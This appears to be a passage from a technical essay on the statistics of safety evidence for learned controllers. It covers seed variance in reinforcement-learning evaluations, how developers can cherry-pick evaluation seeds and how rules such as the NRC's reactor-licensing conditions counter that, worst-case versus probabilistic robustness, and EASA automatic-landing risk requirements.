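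Safety tests are also usually pass-or-fail, so this result is a reason for caution when counting how many seeds pass. A lander that fails 2% of flights has a 36% chance of completing 50 flights without a failure. If the criterion is "no failures in 50", some identical landers will pass and others will fail, and the difference will look like an effect of the training seed.

More seeds also can't compensate for too few test conditions. For the networks without memory, σ_map² was 0.0911. With 64 maps, even infinitely many seeds would leave a margin of about 7.4 points on either side of any estimate for new maps, because of the last term. A developer who tests a hundred landers in the same eight winds has the same problem.

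Statistics over seeds also don't show why one network outperforms another. The LSTM beat the memory-free network by 25 points on average and was ahead on 29 of 30 seeds, with one tie. However, it was mostly using its memory to track how many steps had elapsed. When Reveron-Fonseca gave a memory-free network of the same size one extra input, the number of elapsed steps, that network came within 3.3 points of the LSTM on new maps.

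### Conclusions that depend on the seed

In *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) trained driving controllers in a simulator where collisions add to a cost. They trained the controllers to keep the average cost per episode below 25, and called an episode a catastrophe if its cost exceeded 100. Their new method adds a small reward when an image-and-text model scores the scene as similar to a description of good driving. At the hardest level, they trained the baseline and the new method with ten seeds each and tested every controller on the same 50 episodes.

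The catastrophe rate was 31.6% for the baseline and 19.4% for the new method. Individual controllers ranged from 14% to 60% for the baseline and from 6% to 40% for the new method. The new method did better on nine of the ten seeds. The exception was seed 789, which produced the baseline's best controller (14%) and the new method's worst (40%). Someone who had trained each method only with that seed would have concluded that the new method nearly tripled the catastrophe rate.

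The ten baseline rates give a standard error of about 4.1 points. Treating the 500 episodes as independent would have given 2.1 points, so they carry only about as much information as 130 independent episodes. Tetteh and Fleming avoid assuming that episodes are independent by bootstrapping over controllers instead, which gives a 95% interval of 3.2 to 21.8 points for the reduction.

They also retrained the new method with effectively the same configuration, and the catastrophe rate shifted by about 7 to 8 points at each of three difficulty levels. At the hardest level, the two sets of runs shared four training seeds, on which the rates differed by 11.5 points, almost as much as the 12.2-point improvement. So reusing a seed did not reproduce the same controller. Tetteh and Fleming conclude that the direction of the improvement is detectable but the estimate of its size is imprecise, which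 seems fair.

Part of the improvement may come from the car hardly moving rather than driving better. In 28.6% of the new method's episodes, the car had no cost and earned almost no reward, compared with 5.2% for the baseline. Most of these episodes came from two training seeds. A mean over seeds doesn't show this, because two passive controllers lower the average catastrophe rate just as two skilled ones would.

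At the easiest level, with three seeds per method, the new method was worse, at 32.7% against 14.0%. The bootstrap interval excludes zero, but a stricter permutation test can't confirm the result. There are only 20 ways to divide six controllers into two groups of three, so the one-sided p-value can't fall below 5%, however many test episodes are run.

A simulator with no randomness isolates the effect of the training seed. Thümmler and Kuroda (2026), in *When a neural surrogate cannot accelerate a solver*, replaced one calculation in a simulation of a collapsing star with a neural network. The network isn't a controller, but like a controller's, its outputs change the state it receives next. They counted the steps the simulation ran before it broke down. Repeated runs of one network always gave the same count, so differences between seeds came entirely from training.

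Doubling the network's width and giving the dense core of the star more weight in the training objective both looked clearly harmful when each was tested with one seed. With five seeds each, both changes had a median of 22 steps, against 21 for the unmodified network, so the apparent harm was seed noise.

A single seed can also overstate how well a method typically performs. Their best combination of stabilising techniques lasted 2,625 steps in the original run. Five new training runs of the same combination lasted between 666 and 1,862 steps, with a median of 1,086. The difference could be due to chance, since the original had a one-in-six chance of being the longest of six equally good runs. But a paper with only the original run would have reported a result about 2.4 times the median of the new runs.

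Repeated training can also reveal a failure that depends little on the seed. Networks that Thümmler and Kuroda trained only on the dense core broke down in the outer region in all five cases, and networks trained on the whole star broke down at the core in all five. A developer who sees the same failure with every seed should look for its cause in the data or the design, because another seed is unlikely to remove it.

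### Mean, worst seed and share that pass

Suppose ten landers come from one training method. Nine never violate a safety limit, and one violates it in 20% of episodes. The mean violation rate is 2%, which would satisfy a requirement of at most 5% even though one lander's rate is four times that.

The next table compares the lander example with the driving study's results at the hardest level, where Tetteh and Fleming tested ten controllers per method. The interquartile mean leaves out the two lowest and two highest rates. A controller passes if its rate is at most 5% in the lander example and at most 20% in the driving study.

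| Summary over ten controllers | Lander example | Driving, baseline | Driving, new method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2% | 31.6% | 19.4% |
| Interquartile mean | 0% | 29.3% | 19.0% |
| Mean of the two worst | 10% | 52% | 32% |
| Worst | 20% | 60% | 40% |
| Controllers that pass | 9 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

**The mean** is the chance of a violation if somebody picks one of the ten landers at random and flies it once. It would also be the average rate across a fleet in which every craft received a lander from a separate training run. Most operators install copies of a single controller, so their rate is either 0% or 20%. The mean would be the same if all ten landers violated the limit in 2% of episodes, but the developer would then have to improve the method instead of just discarding one lander. Patterson and colleagues point out that a mean over training runs may not match any actual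 agent. On the Mountain Car task, most of their 1,000 DQN agents scored about −450 and some about −250, so the mean of −425 fell between the two groups.

**The worst seed** does expose the faulty lander, but its result depends on how many landers the developer trains. A rule that judged developers by their worst seed would therefore reward those who trained fewer. In the driving study, the baseline's worst controller had a catastrophe rate of 20% at the easy level, 36% at the medium level and 60% at the hard level. The number of seeds also rose from three to five to ten, so some of the increase may come from looking at more controllers.

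The worst result from a small sample of training runs is also a weak bound on future runs. Wilks's rule applies to controllers as it does to temperatures, so it takes 59 training runs for the worst result to be a 95/95 bound, meaning one that holds for at least 95% of the method's controllers with 95% confidence. With ten runs, the same confidence covers only 74% of controllers.

**A tail average**, such as the mean over the two worst controllers, depends less on one extreme controller. With ten seeds, though, that mean still uses only two controllers, and in the lander example it is half the dangerous controller's violation rate.

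**The share that pass** comes closest to the method claim, but it is sensitive to the limit. Seven of the new driving method's controllers pass, and three of those have a rate of exactly 20%, so only four would pass with a limit of 19%. Nine passes out of ten are also limited evidence, because by the one-sided Clopper–Pearson bound, up to 39% of the method's controllers could still fail.

The choice of summary statistic can change which method looks best. Thümmler and Kuroda ranked five configurations by median survival and again by how many seeds ended in a physically healthy state, and the two rankings differed. The developer should therefore name the summary statistic before training starts.

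### The controller that somebody installs

All five numbers in the lander column stay the same whichever of the ten landers the developer installs. None of them describes the installed controller, so they can't be used to tell whether it is the faulty lander or one of the nine good ones. Testing the installed lander directly can reveal the fault, because a lander that violates the limit in 20% of episodes has about a two-in-a-million chance of completing 59 episodes without a violation.

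Defenders of seed statistics reply that a method whose results change with an arbitrary number is fragile, and that this should lower confidence in everything it produces. The reply has some force when the faults are too rare for the direct test to catch. Suppose bad landers fail in 1% of flights and good ones never fail, and the installed lander has flown 59 times without a failure. A bad lander would manage that 55% of the time. If one training run in ten produces a bad lander, the probability that this one is bad is

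(0.1 × 0.55) / (0.1 × 0.55 + 0.9) ≈ 6%

If half of all training runs produce a bad lander, the probability that the installed one is bad is 36%. The flight record is the same in both cases, and only the statistics over training seeds distinguish them. For faults as frequent as 20%, these statistics make practically no difference, because the flights alone are enough to show whether the lander is bad. The calculation also assumes that the installed lander is an ordinary product of the method, which is false if the developer picked it for its results.

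Seed statistics matter more directly when the operator retrains. If one training run in ten produces a bad lander and the operator retrains every month, the chance of at least one bad lander within a year is 1 − 0.9^12, or 72%. If the operator tests each new lander before installing it, the statistics mainly predict how often a lander will be rejected. An approval meant to cover future landers without testing each one needs evidence about the training method.

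In the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning, from 2024, EASA asks applicants to analyse the stability of the learning algorithm and, as a separate objective, to verify the stability of the trained model across its operating domain. Instability in the algorithm can come from sources such as changes in the training data and the random initial weights, so repeated training with different seeds is a natural way to produce part of the evidence. The paper is guidance, which EASA has since begun to turn into formal specifications. It covers supervised and unsupervised learning but not yet reinforcement learning.

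The 2024 paper doesn't prescribe a number of training runs, so the choice is largely the applicant's. If an applicant did three runs and all of them passed, they could conclude with 95% confidence only that the method fails in at most 63% of runs.

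## Who chooses the seeds, and when

An applicant who decides how many runs to do usually also chooses the seeds, and may do so after seeing some results. That freedom can undermine both a single fixed run and a multi-seed study as safety evidence.

Suppose a lander crashes on 70% of pushes, so 30% of evaluation seeds give a pass. A developer who tries ten seeds has a 97% chance of finding at least one pass to submit (1 − 0.7^10). The submitted run replays exactly and the hashes match, but an assessor who receives only that run can't tell that most of the others ended in a crash.

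A bounding argument gives some protection, because the developer has to explain why the scenario is severe. But if the wind in a fixed run comes from a random generator, the developer can still choose the seed freely, even if the rest of the scenario is well justified, because there is no engineering reason to prefer seed 7 to seed 8. The developer can remove that choice by specifying an explicit gust and arguing that it is severe.

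The same lander would complete 59 flights without a crash less than once in 10^30 attempts, so a developer can't realistically get a passing set by redrawing all 59 seeds at once. But a developer who picks seeds one at a time can fly about 200 landings, keep 59 seeds that passed, and present them as the test. To prevent this, the developer should commit to a single *master seed*, from which a published rule derives all 59, so that replacing one unlucky flight requires replacing them all.

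### Redrawing the whole set

Redrawing a whole set of runs is most likely to get a design wrongly cleared when the design is close to the limit. Suppose 5% of a reactor design's outcomes exceed the temperature limit, exactly at the edge of the 95% standard. Under the 59-run rule, one set of runs wrongly clears the design about 5% of the time. If the analyst may draw five sets and submit the best, the chance rises to 22%.

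| Share of outcomes above the limit | One set of 59 passes | At least one of 5 sets passes | At least one of 50 sets passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.8% | 22% | 92% |
| 7% | 1.4% | 6.7% | 50% |
| 10% | 0.2% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

A developer can also improve the chance of passing by adding seeds after a failed test. If a lander fails a test of 59 flights with no failures allowed, the developer might extend the test to 93 flights with one failure allowed, then to 124 with two and 153 with three. For a lander that fails 5% of flights, these extensions raise the chance of passing from just under 5% to 10.6%.

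How much a redraw can change the temperature bound depends on the number of runs. In *Non-Parametric Order Statistics*, Shockling treated 2,725 peak temperatures from Westinghouse's simulations of large pipe breaks as the complete population, with a known 95th percentile of 1,771°F. For each number of runs, Shockling then drew 10,000 random sets from this population and computed a 95/95 bound from every set.

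| Runs per set | Average bound | Standard deviation of the bounds | Approximate gain from the best of five sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 1,921°F | 101°F | 117°F |
| 124 | 1,859°F | 62°F | 72°F |
| 181 | 1,839°F | 46°F | 53°F |

The last column is a rough estimate that assumes the bounds are normally distributed. The lowest of five bounds is then, on average, 1.16 standard deviations below the mean.

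About 5% of the bounds were below the true percentile regardless of the size of the set, but the shortfall was smaller with more runs. Larger sets therefore don't stop a redraw from clearing a design at the limit, though they reduce what the analyst can gain by redrawing. Shockling argues that regulators and plant operators should both prefer larger sets, since a very low bound is unsafe and a very high one restricts the plant unnecessarily.

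### Seed rules in reactor licensing

American reactor licensing already has rules against redrawing random samples. One set applies to FULL SPECTRUM LOCA, a Westinghouse method used for dozens of operating reactors. It samples uncertain inputs to calculate what happens when a reactor loses coolant through a break of any size. The NRC approved the method with 15 conditions, which *Adaptation of the FULL SPECTRUM LOCA (FSLOCA) Evaluation Methodology to Perform Analysis* (Kobelak, Barber and colleagues, 2024) summarises for Westinghouse.

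Under condition 11, the analyst declares and documents the seeds and the inputs before starting the uncertainty runs. Small and large breaks have separate seeds. Westinghouse writes that the seeds "will not be changed throughout the remainder of the analysis".

The analyst may change the inputs, but if they do so to meet the limits, the submission has to include the changes, the reasons for them, and the earlier results that prompted them. Those results don't have to go through the nuclear quality-assurance checks, and the analyst doesn't have to archive the files behind them. A reviewer would therefore learn that an earlier attempt had failed, but might not be able to reconstruct it.

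Another condition requires two sets of runs for large breaks, one with grid power and one without, and both must meet the limits. This has the opposite effect to a redraw, because the second set gives the design another chance to fail.

The NRC set similar conditions when it approved GE-Hitachi's *TRACG Application for Emergency Core Cooling Systems* (2017), a method for boiling-water reactors:

- The company draws one sample of either 124 or 181 runs. It picks the size in advance and can't change it.
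- With 124 runs it may not drop any result. With 181 it may drop two, but has to decide beforehand whether these will be the two hottest runs, the two with the most local oxidation, or one of each.
- If a licensing analysis gives unacceptable results, the company documents them in a form that auditors can check, along with whatever it changed afterwards.
- It may not draw a new sample when it repeats the analysis, unless the plant has made a major design change, such as a power increase or a new type of fuel.

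The numbers come from the same statistics as the 59-run rule. The method has to bound three results at once: the peak cladding temperature, the worst local oxidation of the cladding, and the oxidation of the whole core. Each extra result adds as many runs as allowing one more failure, so two results need 93 runs and three need 124. If the method also discards two runs, it needs 181 in total.

These conditions refer to samples, but they apply to seeds in much the same way, since a new seed produces a new sample. They also limit choices that a seed rule alone would leave open. With only the seed fixed, an analyst could still look at 181 results before deciding which two to drop.

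GE-Hitachi originally proposed doing 59 runs and then checking whether the results were normally distributed. If they were, it would calculate the bound from their standard deviation, and if not, it would use the highest result as the bound. NRC staff found this inconsistent with their practice of requiring a joint bound on all three results. The proposal also left the choice of formula until after the runs, so the results could influence it.

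In 2024 Westinghouse proposed extending its method to show that the cladding of heavily used fuel won't burst. Kobelak and colleagues kept the seed rule but dropped the requirement to report input changes. According to the NRC's *Safety Evaluation by the Office of Nuclear Reactor Regulation* of April 2026, which concerns a related industry report, the extension changed during the review that led to its approval. So the final conditions may differ from the proposed ones.

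### Choosing a controller and choosing a test

Developers often train several controllers and install the best, which is legitimate as long as only later flights on fresh evaluation seeds count towards approval. Suppose 20 landers are equally good, each with a true average of 230 points and a standard deviation of 30 points between flights. After ten flights each, the highest average will be about 248. The extra 18 points are luck, and they disappear in the fresh flights.

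Choosing the evaluation seed after seeing results is different, because the selected run is itself the evidence. Both developers kept the best of several results, but only the first then collected new evidence.

Even with a fresh test each time, a lander can pass by chance if the developer responds to each failure by submitting another one. If 20 landers each fail on 5% of flights, the chance that at least one completes a 59-flight test without a failure is 63%. Banning second attempts would be harsh, though, because developers do find and repair real faults.

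A regulator could instead make each attempt harder to pass than the last. A lander with a 5% failure rate would have a 2.5% chance of wrongly passing on the first attempt, 1.25% on the second, and half the previous chance on each later one. The total chance of wrongly passing it would never exceed 5%, however many times the developer tries.

| Attempt | Clean flights needed |
|---|---|
| First | 72 |
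| Second | 86 |
| Third | 99 |
| Fourth | 113 |

A developer who passes at the first attempt flies just 13 more landings than under the ordinary rule. The scheme requires an honest count of the attempts, and the American requirement to document failed analyses would help ensure one.

### Fitting a controller to a known test

A developer who can't change the seed can still fit the controller to it. The reactor rules don't fully deal with this, because they let an engineer who fails revise the plant and run the same draws again. Reusing the draws is sensible for a reactor because it makes the comparison fair and prevents engineers from getting a new sample by making a trivial revision. The engineer also changes physical quantities such as power, and a reactor that runs at lower power is generally cooler in every accident, including those outside the sample.

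A network is far more flexible, so training can correct its behaviour on 59 particular pushes and leave it just as bad on all the others. The developer of a learned controller should therefore not know the seeds until after freezing the weights.

Atari games made this problem well known in reinforcement learning, because the standard simulator was deterministic. In *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2018), Machado, Bellemare and colleagues discuss the Brute, a program that ignores the screen, searches for a sequence of actions that scores well, and plays it back.

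"Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment" recommended *sticky actions* to counter memorised action sequences. At every step, the simulator has a 25% chance of repeating the previous action instead of carrying out the new one. If a memorised sequence changes action 20 times, the chance that it runs exactly as planned is 0.75^20, or 0.3%. A player that watches the screen can correct for the delays. The games can still be replayed if the simulator takes the delays from a seeded generator.

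Sticky actions are good at exposing memorised landings but less suitable for estimating a failure rate, unless the real engines also ignore a quarter of new commands. A developer who wants to do both should use sticky actions as a separate check and estimate the rate with disturbances the craft will really meet.

A controller that reads its sensors can memorise too. If the lander's simulator has no sensor noise, the first few readings identify the push, and a large network could learn a separate landing for each of 59 known pushes. An assessor can test for this by changing each push slightly. If the lander lands safely after all 59 original pushes but crashes after many of the changed ones, it has probably memorised the originals.

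A controller that has memorised nothing can still look better than it is if the test conditions drawn happen to suit it. In Reveron-Fonseca's grid-world study, drawing five sets of 64 maps and reporting only the best result would raise the apparent success rate of the networks without memory by about 4.4 points on average.

### Comparing the remedies

**To declare the seeds in advance**, the developer first publishes the hash of the frozen weights, then declares the master seed, the number of flights, the acceptance criterion and how broken episodes will be treated. The developer then flies the set once and reports the result, whatever it is.

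A developer who must declare a master seed before the official test can still try seeds privately first. At one simulated flight per second, the developer can try 50 master seeds in under an hour and declare one that works. The paperwork looks correct because the declaration still comes before the test.

The developer can remove this suspicion by taking the master seed from a public random number generated after the hash appears, such as the following week's lottery result. The hash of the weights is itself a poor seed, because changing the last digit of one weight gives a new hash but hardly affects the controller. The developer could keep making such changes until the seed was favourable.

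**An assessor can choose the seeds.** The developer hands over the frozen controller, and the assessor draws the seeds, runs the flights and releases the seeds afterwards, so the developer can't rehearse the test or train on it. This is the strongest protection available, but the assessor has to be able to run the simulator, and reusing hidden seeds weakens the protection. If a developer may submit fifty versions against the same hidden set, each result gives the developer feedback, and the version that passes may have been the luckiest. The assessor should draw new seeds for each submission.

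Assessors can also abuse the choice of seeds. An assessor who keeps drawing seeds until the lander crashes has found a real fault, which may be very useful, but can't report the result as a failure rate. To settle doubts on both sides, the assessor can deposit the master seed with a third party before receiving the controller.

**Fresh reseeding** suits cases where a developer has already claimed a best result. The checker draws new seeds and repeats the measurement. This is the only one of the four remedies that works well after a result has been claimed, because nobody needs to know how the developer found it. The outcome doesn't depend on trust in the developer, as long as the checker accepts the result from the first new set of seeds.

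The checker can use new evaluation seeds to test whether this lander is as good as the developer claims. To test the training method, the checker has to train again with new training seeds, as Thümmler and Kuroda did to check their longest run.

**Publishing every seed** means listing every flight, including those that failed, with its seed, outcome and controller hash. Readers can't tell from the list alone whether the developer left out a flight, but they can if all the seeds are derived from one master seed.

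| Remedy | Prevents trying several sets | Prevents training on the test | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer declares the seed | Only after the declaration | Only if the weights are already frozen | Private rehearsals |
| Public random number after the freeze | Yes, for each frozen controller | Yes | The developer can still submit many controllers |
| Assessor holds the seeds | Yes, if the assessor draws once | Yes, if the seeds are new each time | The assessor needs the simulator and the developer's trust |
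| Fresh reseeding | Removes the benefit of earlier tries | Removes the benefit of earlier fitting | Somebody has to pay for a second test |
| Publishing every seed | No, but exposes gaps in a set | No | Can't reveal sets that the developer never mentions |

A developer could easily combine these remedies by freezing the lander and publishing its hash, taking the master seed from a later public draw, flying the set once, and publishing all the results. None of these steps requires more flights than the original test.

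### Replaying a statistical study

With the seeds and the other records needed for a replay, an assessor can repeat each of the 59 flights as a fixed run and get the same outcomes, failure count and bound. The assessor can also follow any single crash step by step. Defenders of fixed runs often object that nobody can check a statistic by repeating it, because new random numbers give a different answer, but this is true only when the seeds are missing.

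Seed records are small. Fifty-nine eight-byte seeds take up less than half a kilobyte, and three million take up 24 megabytes. With a master seed, the developer needs to publish only that seed and the rule for deriving the others from it.

Replaying every run takes as much computation as the original study. That is a small amount for the lander, but a full repeat may be impractical when each run is a long reactor calculation. Replaying a sample takes less computation and catches widespread errors, but it is much worse at finding a single false entry. If one of the 59 reported passes was really a crash, replaying ten of the 59 at random has only a 17% chance of finding it.

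A large set of seeds also makes it more likely that at least one replay will deviate. If replays deviate as often as in the pilot experiment by Chance and colleagues, the probability of at least one deviation in 59 replays is 16%. The assessor should therefore first check whether any pass has become a failure, then compare the trajectories within a stated tolerance.

Once published, the seeds are no longer a valid test of later versions, because the developer can train on them. They remain useful for regression tests, which must repeat the same flights every time, but approving the next controller requires newly drawn seeds.

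## What each protocol catches and costs, and how they are combined

The lander's developer can seek approval with a fixed set of named scenarios, with many evaluation seeds on the frozen controller, or with several retrainings. The table compares the three for a small project. Its run counts and times are illustrative and assume one second per simulated flight and five hours per training run.

| | Twelve named scenarios | 59 evaluation seeds | Ten retrainings |
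|---|---|---|---|
| Runs | 12 flights | 59 flights | 10 trainings, then 59 flights per lander |
| Computing time | 12 seconds | 1 minute | 50 hours |
| Claim if every flight passes | This lander meets the limit in these scenarios, and in milder ones if a bounding argument holds | This lander fails less than 5% of flights drawn from the same conditions (95% confidence) | At most 26% of the method's landers would fail the 59-flight test (95% confidence) |
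| Faults it finds | Faults the developer foresaw, however rare | Common faults, foreseen or not | Training that often goes wrong |
| Faults it misses | Faults nobody thought of | Rare faults, and conditions missing from the simulator | Faults in the installed lander, if it isn't one of the ten |
| Work for an assessor | Replay 12 flights and review why the developer chose them | Replay 59 flights and review the distribution of conditions | Replay 590 flights with the saved networks, or spend 50 hours retraining |

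Computing time is a poor measure of the total effort each protocol takes. Twelve flights take seconds to simulate, but engineers can spend weeks choosing them and defending the choice. For the 59 seeds, somebody has to collect records of wind and starting speeds so that the simulator draws conditions in realistic proportions. Retraining takes little extra thought but a lot of computing, and it is the hardest to repeat because an assessor who trains again with the same seeds may get different networks.

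### The chance of finding a fault

Suppose that the lander crashes in 2% of conditions. One randomly drawn flight then has a 2% chance of revealing the fault, and n such flights reveal it at least once with probability 1 − 0.98^n, which is 70% for 59 flights. The next table gives the same calculation for other faults.

| Share of conditions in which the lander crashes | One random flight | 59 random flights | 299 random flights |
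|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 99.8% | over 99.9% |
| 2% | 2% | 70% | 99.8% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 6% | 26% |
| 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.6% | 3% |

A named scenario finds the fault if and only if it lies within the faulty 2% of conditions, so its chance of success is the chance that the developer foresaw the fault and aimed at it correctly. For a fault in 2% of conditions, that chance must be above 70% for the list of scenarios to beat 59 random flights, but for a fault in 0.1% of conditions, about 6% is enough. Named scenarios are therefore most useful for rare faults, and random flights for common faults that nobody expected.

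Using both protocols helps because each can catch faults that the other misses. If the developer has a 50% chance of foreseeing the 2% fault, the list and the 59 flights together miss it 15% of the time (0.5 × 0.3). This assumes that the simulator can produce the faulty condition at random. A condition that nobody thought of is often missing from the simulator too, and then both protocols miss it.

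A tester can also run many seeds within each named condition. Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2025) did this for a learned drone-navigation controller in their US Army-funded work, *Reinforcement Learning Qualification Process (RLQP)*. The drone succeeded in 100% of runs in the baseline condition, 90% with a new type of obstacle and 55% in heavy wind. After they added wind to the training, success in heavy wind rose to 95%. Their presentation gives no run counts, so it isn't clear how precise these rates are.

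A single average would have hidden most of this. If, for illustration, heavy wind occurred on 2% of flights and the other 98% were like the baseline, 59 random flights would have a 41% chance of including at least one failure, compared with 95% for five flights in heavy wind.

Even a large sample only supports claims about the range of conditions it was drawn from. *Adaptive Generalized ZEM-ZEV Feedback Guidance for Planetary Landing* (2020) reports 1,000 simulated landings of a spacecraft with a trained network, all of which respected the flight-path constraint. By the rule for clean runs, that puts the failure rate below 0.3%. But every training flight started at a height of 1,500 metres, with only the horizontal position and the velocity varied. If the test flights did too, the 0.3% bound doesn't apply to a spacecraft that starts at 1,400 metres.

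### Comparing two versions on the same seeds

Developers often need to know whether a new version of a controller is better than the old one. They can fly each version on its own random seeds, or fly both on the same list. Let σ be the standard deviation of a version's score from flight to flight, n the number of flights per version, and ρ the correlation between the two versions' scores on the same seed. The variance of the difference between the two average scores is then

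- 2σ²/n with separate seeds
- 2σ²(1 − ρ)/n with shared seeds

The reduction comes from conditions that affect both versions alike. A hard push, for example, lowers both scores, so its effect disappears when the developer subtracts one from the other. For illustrative values of σ = 30 points, n = 100 and ρ = 0.8, the standard error of the difference is 4.2 points with separate seeds and 1.9 with shared ones. Reaching 1.9 points with separate seeds would take 500 flights per version.

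Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, measured the effect of pairing seeds in a simulated economy of 100 households, where a learned government policy sets taxes. The study compared policies with and without a universal basic income on 22 shared seeds. The correlation between the two outcomes ranged from 0.68 to 0.99, depending on the government's objective and the measure. With one objective, the basic income lowered wealth inequality by 0.039 (95% interval 0.027 to 0.052) on the Gini scale, which runs from 0 to 1. When Sharma analysed the same 44 runs as if they were independent, the interval widened enough to include zero.

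Shared seeds don't help if ρ is zero, and they make the comparison less precise if ρ is negative. A negative ρ could arise if one lander copes well with wind from the left and the other with wind from the right, because a seed that suits one would be bad for the other. The seed also has to produce the same conditions for both versions, which is another reason to give each source of randomness its own generator.

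Sharma's seeds fixed both training and testing, and he suggests that a given seed leads learning towards the same kind of policy with or without the basic income. This may not hold for controllers. Reusing the training seeds in Tetteh and Fleming's driving study did not reproduce the same controllers, so it is safer to measure ρ than to assume it.

For pass-or-fail results, the useful evidence comes from the seeds where the two versions' outcomes differ. Suppose the old lander crashes on 30 of 1,000 seeds and the new one on 20. The strength of the evidence that the new version is better depends on how many of those seeds are the same. If all 20 are among the original 30, the new version fixed ten flights and broke none. Two equally good versions would produce such a one-sided result only 0.2% of the time, so the improvement is convincing. If none of the 20 is among the 30, the new version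 fixed 30 flights and broke 20. Equally good versions would produce a split at least that uneven 20% of the time, so this result is not convincing.

The developer can then replay each flight that newly fails to find out what changed, so a fixed seed list is useful for both statistics and replay.

### When the larger margin belongs to the riskier controller

Control engineers have long argued over a similar choice, between worst-case and probabilistic analysis. *Soft vs. hard bounds in probabilistic robustness analysis*, by Zhu, Huang and Doyle, defines worst-case analysis as computing the maximum of a performance measure over a set of uncertain conditions, while probabilistic analysis assumes a distribution over those conditions and computes the resulting probabilities. The worst-case approach often gives a *deterministic margin*, which is how far the machine's properties can move from their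 expected values before the controller could fail.

It seems natural that a controller with a larger margin should also fail less often. Chen, Aravena and Zhou, in *Risk Analysis in Robust Control* (2005), constructed a counterexample. Their machine has one output y, which should stay at zero, and one command u:

dy/dt = p·y + q·u

Here p determines whether a deviation grows or dies out by itself, and q is the strength of the command. Both are uncertain, with expected values p = −10 and q = 20.

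Controller B applies u = −2y, so dy/dt = (p − 2q)·y, and deviations die out if p < 2q. Controller A has a higher gain but responds with a lag. In the notation of control theory it is 30/(s + 10), and the combined system is stable if both coefficients after s² are positive in

s² + (10 − p)s + (30q − 10p)

This requires p < 10 and p < 3q.

If p and q can each move by up to r in either direction, the worst combination is p = −10 + r with q = 20 − r. Controller B reaches its stability limit when −10 + r = 2(20 − r), which gives r = 16.7. Controller A reaches its limit when −10 + r = 3(20 − r), which gives r = 17.5, so A has the larger margin. If the engineer designs for r = 17, A is stable for every combination in the set, while B is unstable in a corner covering 0.02% of the set.

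To calculate probabilities, Chen and colleagues assume that p and q are independent and normally distributed, with standard deviations of 10 and 5. Controller A becomes unstable when p exceeds 10, which is two standard deviations above its mean and has a probability of 2.3%. Controller B becomes unstable when p − 2q exceeds zero. That quantity has a mean of −50 and a standard deviation of √(10² + 10²) = 14.1, so zero is 3.5 standard deviations above the mean. The table also includes their second example, which has different values.

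| | Margin of A | Margin of B | Chance that A is unstable | Chance that B is unstable | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First example | 17.5 | 16.7 | 1 in 44 | 1 in 4,900 | 112 |
| Second example | 49.6 | 46.4 | 1 in 160 | 1 in 3.5 million | 22,000 |

The rankings differ because the design set with r = 17 leaves out 9% of the machines that could occur. Controller A handles everything in the set and fails a short way outside it, where p is slightly higher. Controller B is weak in a corner of the set where p is unusually high and q is extremely low, but fewer than one machine in a million has both.

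The example assumes a very simple machine, independent normal distributions, and instability as the only kind of failure. A later paper, *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis* (Chen, Zhou and Aravena, 2006), returns to the second example and says only that B may be more robust, because designers seldom know how quickly large deviations become improbable. It recommends plotting the share of stable cases over a wide range of r, which shows whether a controller fails gradually or abruptly beyond its margin.

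The margins also depend on the choice of units. They treat one unit of p and one unit of q as equally large changes, although p has twice the standard deviation. If the engineer measures both in standard deviations, A's margin in the first example is 2.0 and B's is 2.5, and the margins agree with the probabilities in both examples. This weakens the argument against margins, but the engineer needs the standard deviations to make the correction, and they are part of the distribution that worst-case analysis was supposed not to need.

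Rescaling doesn't always help. Suppose one controller fails when a single parameter is more than 2.2 standard deviations too high, and another fails when the deviations of two independent parameters add up to more than 4. The first has a margin of 2.2 and fails 1.4% of the time. The second has a smaller margin of 2.0, because two deviations of 2 add up to 4, but it fails 0.2% of the time.

A regulator who compares learned controllers only by their worst-case margins could therefore prefer the one that will fail more often, while one who looks only at failure rates could approve a controller with a known, avoidable weakness. *Randomized and robust methods for uncertain systems using R-ROMULOC* (Chamanbaz, Dabbene and colleagues, 2018) calls worst-case methods "pessimistic", because the performance they guarantee is usually below the true worst case, and sampling "optimistic", because an untested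 case may still fail. The paper treats the two as complementary, and its software lets an engineer describe a system once and analyse it both ways, as demonstrated on a satellite with long flexible arms.

### Automatic landing: average risk and limit risk

Aviation regulators require both kinds of evidence for autopilots that land airliners in poor visibility. These autopilots are conventional controllers, but regulators face the same problem of many uncertain conditions and very rare accidents when approving them. The European rules are EASA's certification specifications for all-weather operations (CS-AWO), Issue 2 of which dates from May 2022. EASA also publishes acceptable means of compliance, which are methods it has already agreed to accept for meeting a rule.

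The rule on touchdown is EASA's *CS AWO.A.ALS.106 Performance demonstration* (2022). The applicant has to consider at least the aircraft's configuration, weight and centre of gravity, the wind, the radio guidance signal, and tolerances in the equipment. The applicant then calculates two probabilities for each kind of bad landing:

- *Average risk* is the probability when all the variables follow their expected distributions.
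- *Limit risk* is the probability when one variable stays at its most adverse value and the others follow their distributions.

| Event at touchdown | Acceptable average risk | Acceptable limit risk |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 60 m past the runway threshold | 1 in a million | 1 in 100,000 |
| Too far along the runway | 1 in a million (beyond 823 m) | 1 in 100,000 (beyond 914 m) |
| Outer wheels more than 21 m from the centre line | 1 in a million | 1 in 100,000 |
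| Load above the structural limit | 1 in a million | 1 in 100,000 |
| Wing tip, engine or propeller touches the ground before the wheels | 1 in 10 million | 1 in a million |

When wind is the adverse variable, EASA adjusts the average figure according to the probability of that wind instead of using the limit column.

An average can hide a dangerous condition if the condition is rare enough. Suppose that one landing in 10,000 is on a runway with the steepest permitted slope, and that the autopilot lands too far along 1% of the time there. These landings add only one in a million to the average risk, but the limit risk on such a runway would be 1%, which is a thousand times too high. The limit-risk test fixes one variable at its extreme, as worst-case analysis does, and samples the others at random. It therefore covers two variables at their extremes together only when the sampling happens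 to produce that combination.

EASA uses only the worst case for some faults. For normal operation, its *Signal-in-space models for approach and landing simulation and fault analysis* (2022) has the applicant add random noise to the radio guidance signal. When the ground transmitter malfunctions, the signal drifts away from the correct path until a monitor detects the error. The applicant has to find the combination of starting time and drift rate that pushes the aircraft furthest off course, regardless of how often the transmitter drifts that way.

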